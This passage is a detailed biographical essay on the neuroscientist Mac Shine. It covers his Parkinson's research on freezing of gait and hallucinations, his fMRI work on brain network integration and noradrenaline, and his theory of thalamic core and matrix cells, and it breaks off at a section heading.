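# Mac Shine: his career in neuroscience and how he came to write on artificial consciousness

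## Medical training and doctoral research on Parkinson's disease

James M. "Mac" Shine is a professor at the University of Sydney in systems neuroscience, the study of how cells, circuits and brain regions work together to produce behaviour and thought. Much of his research concerns attention, movement and Parkinson's disease. Writers on artificial intelligence cite him for arguing in 2023, with the neuroscientists Jaan Aru and Matthew Larkum, that large language models (AI systems trained on very large amounts of text to predict and produce language) are not conscious and are unlikely to become so soon. Their argument relies on the anatomy of the mammalian brain, especially the loops between its outer layer and the thalamus at its centre. Shine came to study those loops through clinical work with patients who could not move their feet when they wanted to walk and patients who saw things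 that were not there.

He took all his degrees at Sydney. According to his author profile at The Conversation, he received his science degree in 2003, his medical degree in 2007 and his doctorate in 2013. The neurologist Simon Lewis supervised the doctorate. Before starting it, he completed a medical residency and registered as a doctor, according to MIT's biography for a seminar he gave there in July 2026. In 2014 the National Health and Medical Research Council (NHMRC), Australia's main public funder of medical research, awarded him a CJ Martin Fellowship, which he used to study brain-wide networks with the psychologist Russell Poldrack at Stanford University. He returned to Sydney in 2017 to run his own laboratory, according to The Transmitter's profile *Mac Shine*. He has since held a Robinson/SOAR fellowship at the university and a joint fellowship from the NHMRC and Bellberry. In 2020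 he won a Tall Poppy award from the Australian Institute of Policy and Science. On its prize page, *Dr James Shine*, the institute credits him with showing that changes over time in cooperative brain activity relate to people's ability to solve hard problems. The Organization for Human Brain Mapping gave him its Early Career Investigator Award in 2025.

Profiles give Shine different titles because his title changed. The Transmitter still lists him as associate professor of computational systems neurobiology, while Love and Philosophy's interview page, *Systems Neuroscience & why Automaticity Matters for Cognitive Evolution* (2026), calls him professor. The University of Sydney's *BMC 2025 academic promotions* (2025) lists him among staff promoted in the 2024 round but doesn't give ranks. In his own 2026 biography, he confirms that he is a professor and describes his post as the first chair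 in systems neuroscience at that level in Australia.

### From the hospital to the laboratory

Shine said on BJKS Podcast's *104. James Shine* that he worked for a couple of years after his medical training. Nothing in particular drove him out of medicine, and the hospital careers he saw around him looked meaningful, well paid and secure. But they did not satisfy his curiosity about how things worked, and he thought science would.

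Shine had liked physiology in medical school. Students moved quickly through the heart, lungs, liver and kidney, learning how each organ's cells work and how disease stops them. In a 2021 interview, Brain Inspired's *BI 121 Mac Shine*, he said this felt for a long time like being lost in a foreign city, until sometime in the second year he turned a corner and saw how the streets joined up. He has been looking for that feeling ever since.

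Shine's standard example of a good explanation is how the heart pumps blood. Certain heart cells pulse on their own, and fibres carry the pulse to muscle cells. These shorten in a travelling wave, and the way all these cells connect makes the wave squeeze the chambers and drive blood round the body. A doctor can trace these steps in either direction. A heart attack and a faulty valve disrupt them at different points, and each produces distinct signs on an electrocardiogram or an ultrasound scan.

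He found no such chain for the brain. In *Michael Breakspear and Mac Shine explain how brain processing changes* (Middlebrooks, 2025), he recalled being bewildered at his first brain-imaging conference. A single neuron is already hard to describe mathematically, a group of neurons behaves in more complicated ways, and the scanner images seemed to belong to another language altogether. The comparison perhaps gives medicine too much credit, because everybody agrees that a heart is a pump and can tell when an explanation of it is complete, while there is no such agreement about what a brain does.

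Shine also took from medicine a respect for anatomy, which he called the "ultimate arbiter" in the Brain Inspired interview. Even a beautiful theory can need a connection that the brain does not have. He stressed that brains are physical organs like any other, and that neurons use the same molecular pump as heart and kidney cells to move sodium and potassium across their membranes. He also cautioned that much of what neuroscientists know about the brain's wiring comes from animals, and that human wiring sometimes differs in ways whose importance nobody yet understands.

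### The parts of the brain and the scanner

Perception, planning and deliberate thought depend largely on the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer. The basal ganglia, deep in the brain, help to select actions. In Parkinson's disease they lose much of their supply of dopamine, a chemical messenger, and movement becomes slow and hard to start. The thalamus, at the centre of the brain, exchanges signals with the whole cortex, and the basal ganglia act on the cortex largely through the thalamus. The cerebellum, at the back of the head, helps to predict and automate practised actions. The ascending arousal system is a set of cell groups, mostly in the brainstem, that change how responsive other neurons are by releasing chemicals such as noradrenaline widely through the brain.

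Shine's main instrument is functional MRI, a form of brain scanning that tracks blood oxygen as an indirect sign of neural activity. Haemoglobin has different magnetic properties when it is carrying oxygen and when it is not, and the ratio between the two forms shifts when neurons receive more input or fire more often. In the Parkinson's studies, the scanner imaged the whole brain every three seconds, in blocks about four millimetres on a side. Each block contains a great many neurons, so the scans cannot show what any single neuron is doing. Because they cover the whole brain, however, researchers can test whether the signals in two distant regions rise and fall together, a relation called functional connectivity. This measure does not show whether a nerve fibre joins the two regions or which of them leads.

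### Freezing of gait

Freezing of gait is a symptom of Parkinson's disease in which a person trying to walk is briefly unable to step forward. Patients report that their feet feel glued to the floor. A narrow doorway or a second task done while walking can bring on an episode, and a visual or sound cue can end it. Some patients have similar episodes in their hand movements and speech. A fault in the legs or in one movement centre would not easily explain this pattern, since the same person walks normally a moment later. It looks more like a breakdown in coordination, and Lewis's clinic set out to test that idea.

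Patients cannot walk inside an MRI scanner, so the clinic used a virtual corridor. Patients lay on their backs, watched the corridor from a walker's point of view and moved through it by pressing two foot pedals in alternation. Pressing twice with the same foot did not move them forward. They were to walk when they saw the word WALK in green and halt when they saw STOP in red. Harder stretches used the names of colours instead. Half the patients had learned that a colour word printed in its own colour meant "walk" and a mismatched one meant "stop", and the other half had learned the reverse. The researchers counted a "motor arrest" whenever the gap between two steps was more than twice that patient's most common gap. They used the most common gap rather than the average because a few long freezes would have raised the average.

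For *Exploring the cortical and subcortical functional magnetic resonance imaging changes* (*Brain*, March 2013), Shine, Matar and colleagues scanned 18 men with an average age of about 67 who had gone without their medication overnight. All of them froze in real turning tests outside the scanner, for between 2 and 62 per cent of the time. In the virtual corridor, they had between 7 and 116 arrests each. The researchers compared each patient's arrests with his periods of steady stepping.

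During arrests, the signal fell in the parts of the cortex that handle movement and touch, and rose in frontal and parietal regions that support deliberate control. It also fell in the thalamus and in two parts of the basal ganglia, the caudate nucleus and the globus pallidus. Mental effort might have explained some of these changes, since the coded instructions caused more arrests, so a further analysis compared the arrests with the whole of the harder stretches. The globus pallidus still showed a drop, and so did the subthalamic nucleus, a small structure that can act as a brake on movement. The signal also dropped in the mesencephalic locomotor region, a brainstem area that helps to drive stepping, and this drop was larger in men who froze more severely in real life. The rise in the frontal and parietal cortex was smaller in the worst-affected men, which would fit with those regions helping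 to compensate.

Shine and his co-authors took the changes in the basal ganglia as support for the idea that a sudden burst of output from these regions stops the legs. This output is inhibitory, so a burst would suppress activity in the thalamus and brainstem. But the scans showed less signal in the globus pallidus, and they measured blood oxygen, which reflects a region's inputs as well as its firing. A burst of output is one possible explanation for that drop, and it depends on a prior model of how the basal ganglia work.

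Every man in that study froze, so it could not separate what is specific to freezing from what happens when any patient stops. It also did not show whether the regions whose signals changed during an arrest had been communicating. A follow-up by Shine, Matar and colleagues, *Freezing of gait in Parkinson's disease is associated with functional decoupling*, published in *Brain* in October 2013, addressed both problems. It compared ten patients who froze with ten who did not. Each patient did the task twice, about four weeks apart, once on medication and once at least 18 hours after the last dose.

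The team used independent component analysis, a statistical method, to identify 20 sets of brain locations whose signals varied together. From these they picked five familiar networks: one for movement, one for the basal ganglia, a "ventral attention" network that responds to important events, and a "cognitive control" network in each hemisphere, used for deliberate, rule-based tasks. During the task, all the patients used the left control network and the attention network, and their two control networks became more closely coupled. In the patients who froze, unlike the others, the basal ganglia network was decoupled from the cortical control networks in both hemispheres, and this decoupling was associated with motor arrests.

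The study compared only ten freezers with ten other patients, which limits how much its results can show. Off medication, the freezers averaged 44.8 arrests and the others 14.8. On medication, the averages were 30.0 and 12.7. The standard deviation among the freezers off medication was 45.2, about as large as their average, so a few patients could have shifted that average considerably. The freezers had also had the disease for longer, 7.3 years against 4.8, and scored somewhat worse on general movement tests. Neither difference was statistically significant, but a real difference could easily have been missed in groups this small, and longer illness might account for part of the decoupling. The comparison patients had never frozen in daily life but still had a dozen or so arrests in the scanner, which suggests that the measure picks up ordinary hesitations along with freezing.

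The decoupling study also reused patients. Fourteen of its twenty, including all ten who did not freeze, had already taken part in the group's earlier scanning work. That work included *Differential Neural Activation Patterns in Patients with Parkinson's Disease* (2013), for which Shine, Matar and colleagues scanned 14 patients with freezing and 15 without. Both groups used the cognitive control network when the task got harder, but the freezers showed less activity in the pre-supplementary motor area, which helps to prepare movements, and in the anterior insula, a hub of the attention network. The 2013 papers agree, but their results come partly from the same people. They can establish that a large difference in coordination exists in this clinic's patients during this task, but not its precise size or whether the decoupling causes an arrest or follows from it.

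The group explained these results roughly as follows. Healthy people walk without thinking, relying largely on the basal ganglia. Parkinson's disease weakens that automatic control, so patients use the cortex to steer their steps deliberately. This works until something else needs the same cortical network, such as a doorway or a question from a companion. The competing demands produce a conflict signal, the subthalamic nucleus suppresses movement, and the legs stop. Shine, Moustafa and colleagues (2013) developed the argument with Michael Frank of Brown University in *The role of frontostriatal impairment in freezing of gait in Parkinson's disease*. They pointed out that people who freeze also do badly on tests that require switching between rules or handling conflicting information, as the theory predicts. Shine continued to write about automatic control after his doctorate, arguing in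 2014 that the ability to hand practised tasks down to lower parts of the brain, notably the cerebellum, helped human thought to evolve.

### What later studies of freezing found

The general claim has held up better than the details. A 2022 review, *Imaging the neural underpinnings of freezing of gait in Parkinson's disease*, described the virtual-reality results as consistent and accepted motor arrests as a workable substitute for real episodes, because patients who report worse freezing have more arrests. In *Non-motor network decoupling accompanies conversion to freezing of gait in Parkinson's disease* (2020), D'Cruz, Chalavi and colleagues studied patients before and after they began to freeze, and found that non-motor network decoupling accompanied the change. This design is stronger than comparing two groups on one occasion, because it makes the decoupling harder to attribute to differences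 between people who freeze and people who do not. The team worked in Leuven, though one member, Moran Gilat, had also co-written the 18-patient study.

The theory of a single mechanism has held up less well, and Shine took part in the work that complicated it. *The functional network signature of heterogeneity in freezing of gait* (2018) reported brain scans of 41 patients with freezing, more than twice as many as the largest of the *Brain* studies of 2013. It started from the premise that earlier research had produced inconsistent results because it treated freezing as uniform. The study combined three measures into one severity score: difficulty switching between rules, unevenness in the timing of steps, and patients' own reports of anxiety and depression. It related brain connectivity to this score and to each of its parts. The results again pointed to a failure across systems, but one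 that involved anxiety as well as cognitive and motor problems, and different patients may freeze for different reasons.

*Freezing of gait in Parkinson's disease is related to imbalanced stopping-related cortical activity* (2024) offers a rival account that places the fault in the cortex. It proposes that freezing comes from a sudden imbalance between the supplementary motor area and the prefrontal cortex, both of which take part in ordinary stopping. The evidence comes from near-infrared light shone through the skull, which reaches only the outer cortex and so cannot test what the basal ganglia are doing at that moment. The two accounts may therefore describe different parts of one circuit.

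### Visual hallucinations

Some people with Parkinson's disease see animals or people who are not there, or mistake one object for another. Damage to the eye or to the visual cortex explains only part of this. In his doctoral work, Shine proposed that the networks that control attention might also be at fault. He and his colleagues published this explanation in the journal *Movement Disorders* in 2011.

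The hypothesis involves three networks. The dorsal attention network lets a person direct attention on purpose and examine what is in front of them. The ventral attention network marks things as important. The default mode network is most active when people remember, imagine or let their minds wander. A patient might glimpse a coat on a chair in a dim room. A healthy brain would engage the dorsal network, and a second look would show that the object is a coat. If the patient cannot engage that network, the default network supplies an image from memory, the ventral network marks the image as important, and the patient sees a man sitting there. The hypothesis attributes this to an imbalance between the networks, much like the explanation of freezing, and does not require any of them to be destroyed.

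To test this, the group scanned 22 patients while they looked at pictures, some of which contained a second, hidden image (as in the drawing that shows both a vase and two faces). Patients said whether they saw one image or two. They could err by missing a hidden image or by reporting one that did not exist, and earlier work had found that patients who hallucinate make more of these errors. Patients who made many errors showed less activity in the frontal and parietal hubs of the dorsal attention network, as the hypothesis had predicted. The test was fair but limited, because misreading a drawing is much milder than hallucinating a stranger in the living room, and general cognitive decline might also produce both the weak activity and the errors.

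Later studies by Shine and his colleagues shifted the emphasis from attention to the default network. In 2015 they reported abnormal connectivity between that network and the visual system in patients who hallucinate. In 2020 they linked mind-wandering in such patients to coupling between the default network and the primary visual cortex, where signals from the eyes first reach the cortex. A failure of the dorsal network could still be what lets the images through, since the newer results mainly concern where the images come from.

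## Stanford and the study of whole-brain networks

Shine's clinical research had suggested that people can freeze or hallucinate because brain regions fail to coordinate, even when each region still works. During his fellowship at Stanford, he studied how this coordination changes from moment to moment in healthy people. He worked under Russell Poldrack, whom he described to Middlebrooks as a "fantastic mentor". Poldrack promotes open science, in which researchers share their data and methods so that others can check them. Shine and Poldrack worked mostly with scans that were already public and published their code.

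Researchers had usually calculated the connectivity between two regions as an average over a whole scan of about ten minutes. This can mislead, because two regions that work together for the first half of a scan and separately for the second half will look moderately connected throughout. In *The Dynamics of Functional Brain Networks*, published in *Neuron* in 2016, Shine, Bissett and colleagues tried to follow the connections as they changed.

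### How the *Neuron* paper measured integration

The scans came from the Human Connectome Project, a public collection of brain images. A hundred unrelated adults, average age about 29, had each rested in a scanner for fourteen and a half minutes. The scanner took an image of the whole brain every 0.72 seconds, about four times as often as in the Parkinson's studies. Shine's team excluded eight people whose scans contained too much movement or other interference, leaving 92.

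The researchers divided the brain into 375 regions and averaged the signal within each. For every pair of regions, they multiplied the change in one signal from one image to the next by the change in the other. The product is positive when both signals rise or both fall, and negative when they move in opposite directions. They scaled the products, because some regions' signals vary more than others', and averaged them over 14 images, or about ten seconds. By sliding this window along the scan, they mapped how the connections among all 375 regions changed over time.

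Within each window, an algorithm sorted the regions into modules, which are groups whose members have stronger connections with one another than with the rest of the brain. The algorithm can give slightly different answers each time, so the team ran it 500 times per window and took a consensus. They then gave each region a score, the participation coefficient, for how widely it spread its connections across the modules:

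B = 1 − Σ (kₛ / k)²

Here k is the total strength of the region's positive connections, and kₛ is the strength of those that go to module s, so the fraction is the share of the region's connections that go to that module. The formula squares these shares, adds them up and subtracts the total from 1. If all of a region's connections lie in one module, that share is 1 and the score is 0. If they are spread evenly over four modules, each share is a quarter and each square is a sixteenth, so the squares add up to a quarter and the score is 0.75. A region with 70 per cent of its connections in its own module and 10 per cent in each of three others scores 0.48.

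The team averaged these scores over all regions to measure network integration, the degree to which separate groups of brain regions are active in a coordinated way. The opposite is segregation, in which regions connect mostly within their own modules. The score depends on how a region's connections are spread across modules, not on how strong they are, so a region with weak connections to every module can score highly. Its maximum also rises with the number of modules, from 0.5 for two to 0.75 for four. A window might therefore look more integrated just because the algorithm found more modules in it, but the team found almost no correlation between integration and the number of modules (r = 0.03).

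Finally, a clustering algorithm sorted each person's windows into two types, one more integrated and one more segregated. People at rest moved between the two at irregular intervals and spent about 70 per cent of the time in the integrated one. An algorithm set to find two groups will find two, even if the brain varies along a smooth scale. The researchers tried up to 20 groups and judged the results similar to the two-way split, but the two types may still not be distinct states.

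### Integration and performance

The same people had also done seven tasks in the scanner. The hardest was the N-back task, in which a person watches a series of items and reports whether each one matches the item shown a set number of steps earlier. At two steps back, this takes constant effort because the items to remember keep changing. Before measuring connectivity, the team removed each region's average response to the task, since two regions that both react to a picture would otherwise seem connected.

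Integration rose and fell with the blocks of the N-back task (r = 0.52). All 375 regions had more links across modules during the task than at rest, and the increase was largest in frontal and parietal cortex, the thalamus and the striatum (the main input region of the basal ganglia). Of the seven tasks, the N-back produced the most integration and a simple task of repeated movements produced the least.

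The team related this to performance using a drift diffusion model, which treats a decision as a gradual build-up of evidence that ends when the evidence reaches a threshold. From a person's accuracy and response times, the model estimates how fast evidence builds up, how much time the person spends seeing the item and pressing the button, and how cautious the person is. People with more integrated networks during the task built up evidence faster and spent less time seeing and pressing. Caution was not related to integration. The team found the same pattern in a second group of 92 people.

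Shine and colleagues wrote in their summary that integrated states "enable" faster and more accurate performance, which is a stronger claim than the evidence supports. People whose brains were more integrated tended to do better, but this doesn't show that any one person does better when his or her brain is more integrated. A third trait, such as motivation, could produce both the integration and the better performance. The researchers conceded that brain scans alone couldn't show whether integration helps regions to communicate or is merely a by-product of their communicating more.

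### The *eLife* rejection and the arousal system

Shine first sent a version of the paper to the journal *eLife*, where the editor Tim Behrens rejected it. As Shine told the BJKS Podcast, the message was that he had found an interesting pattern but had not explained how a brain could produce it. He was cranky about the decision at first, but later called it the best rejection he ever had. Years afterwards he thanked Behrens, who said he didn't remember it.

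A draft the team made public in November 2015 shows what was missing, though it may not be the exact version that *eLife* saw. *Dynamic fluctuations in global brain network topology characterize functional states during rest* (Shine, Bell and colleagues, 2015) already reported the two states, the effect of the tasks and the link with performance. To interpret these results, the team drew on global workspace theories, which hold that information becomes conscious when the brain distributes it widely, and suggested that their measure might track activity in such a workspace. Shine was therefore connecting his network measures with consciousness eight years before he wrote about machines, but only as speculation in a discussion section, and the study did not test whether anybody was conscious of anything.

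Shine and Poldrack spent most of a year looking for a cause. Shine read about strokes, anaesthesia and brain stimulation, and revisited what he had learned about the deeper parts of the brain during his Parkinson's training. He settled on the ascending arousal system, particularly the locus coeruleus, a small cell group in the brainstem that sends noradrenaline almost everywhere. Noradrenaline can raise a neuron's gain, which is how sharply its output responds to a change in its input. If gain rises across the whole brain, signals from distant regions have more effect, and regions that had been working separately may start to work together. The locus coeruleus could therefore reorganise the entire network without sending specific instructions to any part of it.

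The first evidence was indirect. Recordings in monkeys had shown that the pupil widens and narrows with activity in the locus coeruleus, even when the light is constant. A collaborator had scans of 14 people who had rested for eight minutes while a camera measured one pupil. When the pupil was wider, the brain tended to be more integrated. The average correlation was 0.24, so pupil size accounted for about 6 per cent of the variation in integration. Shine said on the podcast that this was a very small sample compared with the "couple hundred" people in the rest of the paper, but he thought it was enough to suggest a cause that others could test. Pupil size also reflects more than one chemical system, and the authors acknowledged that acetylcholine or parts of the thalamus might contribute. *Neuron* published the paper in autumn 2016.

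### Testing the cause with a drug and a model

The pupil result was only a correlation, and nobody Shine knew of had yet stimulated the locus coeruleus during a brain scan. That left him two ways to intervene, which were to change noradrenaline in people with a drug or to change gain in a simulation.

For the drug study he worked with Sander Nieuwenhuis of Leiden University. In *Catecholaminergic manipulation alters dynamic network topology across cognitive states*, Shine, van den Brink and colleagues (2018) analysed two sets of scans of people who had taken atomoxetine, which slows the removal of noradrenaline from the gaps between neurons. Each person also took a placebo on another day, and neither the volunteers nor the experimenters knew which was which. Atomoxetine made the brain more segregated in 24 people at rest but more integrated in 19 people doing the N-back task. These results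 suggest that noradrenaline does not simply integrate the brain.

Shine described these results on the podcast as "lovely and confusing". The paper offers an explanation based on experiments in rodents. The locus coeruleus fires steadily, with short bursts when something important happens. Extra noradrenaline acts on the locus coeruleus itself and quietens the steady firing, which would leave a resting brain more segregated. A demanding task triggers bursts, and the drug strengthens their effect. Consistent with this, the link between pupil size and integration at rest was stronger after the drug than after the placebo.

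The explanation is plausible, but the study was not a clean test of it. The team had preregistered its plans for the resting scans but formed the hypothesis about the task only after seeing interim results. The two experiments also used different people and different doses, 40 milligrams at rest and 60 during the task. Giving the same people the same dose in both conditions would separate the effect of the task from these differences. Atomoxetine also affects dopamine and other chemicals besides noradrenaline. The resting result has some outside support. The 2019 review *Brainstem Modulation of Large-Scale Intrinsic Cortical Activity Correlations* cites a study in which atomoxetine lowered one measure of integration in macaques.

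Shine and Poldrack began the simulation by themselves. Adjusting one setting changed everything, while adjusting another had no effect at first and then a sudden one. Poldrack suggested that Shine, who was about to move back to Australia, get help from Michael Breakspear, a specialist in mathematical models of the brain. Shine was terrified of approaching him. Breakspear's student Matthew Aburn rebuilt the code, and *eLife* published the results as *The modulation of neural gain facilitates a transition* (Shine, Aburn and colleagues, 2018).

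The model simulates brain regions connected according to a map of the macaque brain. Each region is an oscillator described by two equations that keep only the basic behaviour of a neuron. The researchers varied gain, which makes a region's response to its input steeper, and excitability, which amplifies its output. They converted the simulated activity into the signal a scanner would record and calculated participation coefficients as they had for real people.

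At low gain, the regions had little effect on one another and fluctuated with their own noise. As gain rose smoothly, the regions abruptly began to oscillate in step at a certain point, and integration increased. Shine compared this to water, which heats gradually and then boils. The effect was strongest in well-connected frontal and parietal regions. Integration also varied most over time near this transition, which might explain why a resting brain drifts between more and less integrated states.

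The model shows that gain could do what Shine proposed, but not that it does so in a living brain. Integration peaked at high gain only when excitability, the model's other setting, was moderate. Shine told Middlebrooks in 2025 that the simulation matched the scans only in some "pockets" of its settings.

### The dispute over time-varying connectivity

All of this assumes that the connections measured in the resting brain really change from one moment to the next. The most basic objection is that chance alone could produce the apparent changes. Before calculating connectivity, the *Neuron* team filtered the signals to keep fluctuations that take between about 8 and 14 seconds to complete, so a ten-second window holds roughly one rise and fall. Two regions with a constant relationship will look closely connected in some of these windows and unconnected in others, much as a fair coin gives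 runs of heads. Head movement can also create false connections, because it disturbs the signal in many places at once. And people who lie in a dark, warm scanner with nothing to do get drowsy, which changes activity across the whole brain.

Shine and colleagues replied to the first two points. Integration had almost no correlation with head movement (r = 0.01). To account for chance, they simulated 2,500 sets of scans in which the true connections never changed. About 16 per cent of the shifts between windows in the real data were larger than 95 per cent of those in the simulations. They also found the same patterns in a second scan of the same people, in a second group of 92, and in 152 people scanned elsewhere. These replications are weaker evidence than they look, because a method that mistakes noise for change will do so in every dataset. The comparison with simulations addresses the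 objection directly, but it depends on the simulations being realistic. In the drug study, Shine's team used a similar test and warned that such tests often can't tell whether connections are changing.

Drowsiness is harder to rule out. In *Temporal metastates are associated with differential patterns of time-resolved connectivity* (*PNAS*, 2016), Shine, Koyejo and Poldrack looked for changes across 84 scans of one man, taken over 18 months. He is listed as R.A.P., Poldrack's initials. The scans fell into two types. The man had rated himself as more attentive and lively on days when his scan was of the more integrated type, and as more drowsy, sluggish and tired on the other days. Caffeine and food affected his ratings of tiredness but had no relation to the type of scan, so they argued that drowsiness did not fully explain the difference. They accepted that only a simultaneous recording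 of the brain's electrical activity, which shows when a person is falling asleep, could settle the question. They found two similar types in 138 scans of a second man, but he had not rated his mood or attention.

Critics treat drowsiness as a contaminant, while Shine argues that arousal drives integration. If he is right, a sleepy brain should be less integrated, and removing the effects of sleepiness would remove part of what he wants to explain. But a brain slowly falling asleep is a much less interesting finding than one that reorganises itself every few seconds to suit its needs, and the two are hard to tell apart using resting scans alone.

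The evidence is stronger for changes that follow a task or a drug, because chance errors should not line up with the blocks of the N-back task or differ between a drug and a placebo. Recent studies have relied on such comparisons. For *Catecholaminergic Modulation of Large‐Scale Network Dynamics Is Tied to the Reconfiguration* (2024), Hill, Korponay and colleagues gave 59 healthy people methylphenidate, a stimulant that acts on dopamine and noradrenaline, and found that it changed how long their resting brains spent in different network states.

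Researchers still dispute in 2026 how much the brain's network changes spontaneously at rest, partly because they measure the changes in different ways. In the 2018 drug study, atomoxetine made many regions switch between modules more often, even at rest. *Multi-receptor whole-brain modeling reveals affinity-driven chemoarchitectural mechanism of virtual atomoxetine action* compared the brain's overall pattern of connections from one time window to the next and found that the same drug made the resting brain more stable. Both results could be true, since single regions can change modules while the overall pattern holds steady.

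## The Sydney laboratory and its theory of the thalamus

When Shine set up his laboratory in 2017, he could measure how closely distant parts of the brain worked together, but he could say little about which cells coordinated them. According to The Transmitter, the laboratory focuses on linking detailed models of neurons to the network patterns in brain scans. Its members start with anatomy, much of it from animals, to learn which connections exist. They use computer models to work out what those connections could do, and scans to check whether people's brains behave that way.

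Finn, Poldrack and Shine (2023) argued for this use of scanning in *Functional neuroimaging as a catalyst for integrated neuroscience*, an opinion article in *Nature*. They wrote that researchers who study mouse neurons, human thought, patients or mathematical models rarely build on one another's work, and that functional MRI could connect them. It covers the whole brain, including the deep structures, and gives the same kind of measurement in mice and people. Electrodes on the scalp respond much faster but mostly detect activity near the surface. Optical methods follow mouse neurons more directly but usually miss activity beneath the cortex.

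Their most persuasive examples combine scanning with optogenetics, which uses light to switch chosen cells on or off. In lightly anaesthetised rodents, this shows how one type of cell changes activity across the whole brain, and researchers can then look for a similar pattern in people. Controlling the cells with light provides the evidence about causes, while scanning adds a measure that different fields can share. Finn and colleagues admitted that recording cells during a scan does not by itself explain how the cells' activity produces the scanner's signal. Avram Holmes was harsher in The Transmitter's *To make a meaningful contribution to neuroscience, fMRI must break out of its silo*, writing that fMRI will go on producing isolated findings without links from genes and cells up to behaviour.

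Shine has since helped to map how the fields divide. Slides in NIMH's *Neurosalience Live Audience Podcast* (2026) describe an unfinished project that sorted 461,316 items of neuroscience research into 175 clusters, then merged these into five territories. The team reported that language alone did not make clear what the fields' concepts, such as attention, refer to.

### The physicists

Shine hired Eli Müller, a physicist, as his first postdoctoral researcher because he wanted someone who could build computer models at a high level. Another postdoctoral researcher, Brandon Munn, also belongs to the university's School of Physics. The two gave the group a different way to think about neurons that send signals to many areas at once. Such a neuron is badly suited to carrying a specific message, but it could act like heat in a glass of water, which lets all the molecules move more freely without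 pushing them in any particular direction.

Breakspear, who had helped with the model of neural gain, works at the University of Newcastle in Australia. He told Middlebrooks that a modeller should start with a definite question and simplify the model until it has only the detail needed to answer that question. When he and Shine write together, Shine adds biological detail and Breakspear removes some of it. Breakspear also introduced Shine to criticality, the state of a system close to an abrupt change in behaviour.

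In 2024 Munn, Shine and Breakspear published a study that used a method from physics to compare the activity of single neurons with that of progressively larger groups. Some properties of the activity stayed the same at every size and across several species. This is encouraging for researchers who use brain scanners, which detect only large groups of neurons. But such a pattern reveals little about which cells produce it, so the laboratory still needs anatomical evidence to identify them.

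### Handing practised tasks to the cerebellum

The theory of the thalamus began with a question from Shine's father, the evolutionary biologist Rick Shine. Towards the end of his son's doctorate, Rick remarked that his grandson Tyler, then about fifteen months old, had recently been stumbling and concentrating on every step but now ran about without effort. He asked what had happened in the boy's brain.

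Shine and Shine (2014) proposed in *Delegation to automaticity* that practice shifts control from the cortex to the cerebellum. Beginners rely on the cortex, which is flexible but can't support full attention to several things at once. The cerebellum is rigid but reliable. The basal ganglia train it by reinforcing the responses that work, and switch control back to the cortex if circumstances change.

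Shine told Brain Inspired why he doubted many researchers' view that the basal ganglia themselves stored habits. The striatum has far fewer cells than the cortex that sends it input, so it has to compress that input and is poorly suited to storing a precise movement. The cerebellum contains more than half of the brain's neurons, most of them tiny granule cells, and spreads each input across many of these cells, which makes it easier to distinguish situations that differ only slightly.

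Father and son also proposed that upright walking drove the evolution of this ability. An animal on two legs must constantly correct its balance, and an ancestor who had to think about each correction would have been slow to notice a predator. Natural selection would have favoured those who could leave the corrections to lower parts of the brain. Their descendants could then use the same system for thinking and emotion. The two men accepted that other animals also form habits, and claimed only that humans do so more.

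This evolutionary part is the weaker half of the paper. It dates the rapid growth of the human brain to about 2.4 million years ago, soon after upright walking, but the footprints at Laetoli in Tanzania show that human relatives walked upright more than a million years before that. *A cerebellar substrate for cognition evolved multiple times independently in mammals* reports that the outer parts of the cerebellum expanded in apes, toothed whales, and seals and their relatives. This supports a link between the cerebellum and intelligent behaviour, but upright walking can't be the only route to a larger cerebellum, since whales don't walk. The claim that the cerebellum contributes to thought has better support. According to *How does the cerebellum contribute to cognitive functions?*, most of the human cerebellum probably has little to do with controlling movement, and damage to the cerebellum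 can impair thinking, though often more subtly than it impairs movement.

### Core and matrix cells

The cerebellum sends signals to the cortex through the thalamus, which neuroscientists had long treated as a relay. Signals from the eye, for instance, pass through one part of it on their way to the visual cortex. The neuroanatomist Ted Jones found that only some of its cells fit the description of a relay. Core cells, which he identified by the protein parvalbumin, project precisely to small areas, mainly in the middle layers of the cortex. Matrix cells contain a different protein, calbindin, and project diffusely, often across several areas and mostly to the upper layers. Most parts of the thalamus contain both types, in different proportions.

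While explaining the brain's anatomy to Müller, Shine noticed that he didn't know how the basal ganglia and the cerebellum connected to these two kinds of cell. Charlie Wilson, a basal ganglia researcher in Texas, directed him to a 2009 study of rats by Kuramoto and colleagues, who had used the same stains as Jones to trace connections in the part of the thalamus that deals with movement. Core cells there received mainly excitatory signals from the cerebellum, while matrix cells received mainly inhibitory signals from the globus pallidus, an output of the basal ganglia. Shine spent most of a year working out what this might mean.

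### How each pathway might change the next brain state

Shine (2020) presented the result in *The thalamus integrates the macrosystems of the brain*. He pictured the activity of the whole cortex at one moment as the position of a ball on a landscape. Valleys are patterns of activity that the brain tends to fall into, and hills are patterns that take a lot of extra neural activity to reach. The landscape stands for an equation, which in words is:

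change in a region's activity = weighted previous activity + gain(input from connected regions) + noise

The connections between regions shape the landscape, and the thalamus can alter it from moment to moment. Shine proposed that a signal from core cells briefly deepens one valley, so that the cortical circuit there runs in a fixed, predictable way. Several such circuits can run at once without disturbing one another. A signal from matrix cells flattens a small part of the landscape, so that activity can move into any of several neighbouring valleys. Because matrix cells reach many areas together, they also bind those areas into a single state, and the brain can hold only one such state at a time.

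The cerebellum would therefore use core cells to run a learned sequence, deepening the valley for each step just before it is due. The basal ganglia would use matrix cells to introduce variety. Within the basal ganglia, the globus pallidus normally inhibits the matrix cells, so they become active when the striatum inhibits the globus pallidus. In older models this process releases one chosen action, but in Shine's it allows a limited search among alternatives. He linked the cerebellar route to the fast, automatic thinking that the psychologist Daniel Kahneman called "system one", and the basal ganglia route to slow, deliberate "system two". The host of Stimulating Brains' *#9* hoped the theory could transform deep brain stimulation, a treatment for Parkinson's disease that uses implanted electrodes.

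Shine drew one of his examples from shooting at a basketball hoop in his back garden. When he first tried free throws again, he kept changing his technique, tucking in an elbow or turning his shoulders. On his theory, a run of misses leads the basal ganglia to release some matrix cells, which raise activity in cortical areas close to those already in use. The next attempt is still a throw, but slightly different from the last.

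Meanwhile, each movement sends a copy of its command to the cerebellum, which gradually learns the sequence that gets the ball in. After that, he only has to bend his knees, and the cerebellum prompts the cortex, through core cells, to raise his arms and then flick his wrist. He can now hold a conversation while shooting. If a gust of wind makes the cerebellum's predictions fail, he has to pay attention again.

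Shine pointed out that the cerebellum learns by comparing its output with a template, not by reward, so something else has to signal which throws in the example were worth copying. The 2014 paper attributed this role to the basal ganglia. The 2020 paper lists some indirect connections through which they could do this, but leaves the function of those connections to future work.

### Measured anatomy and proposed function

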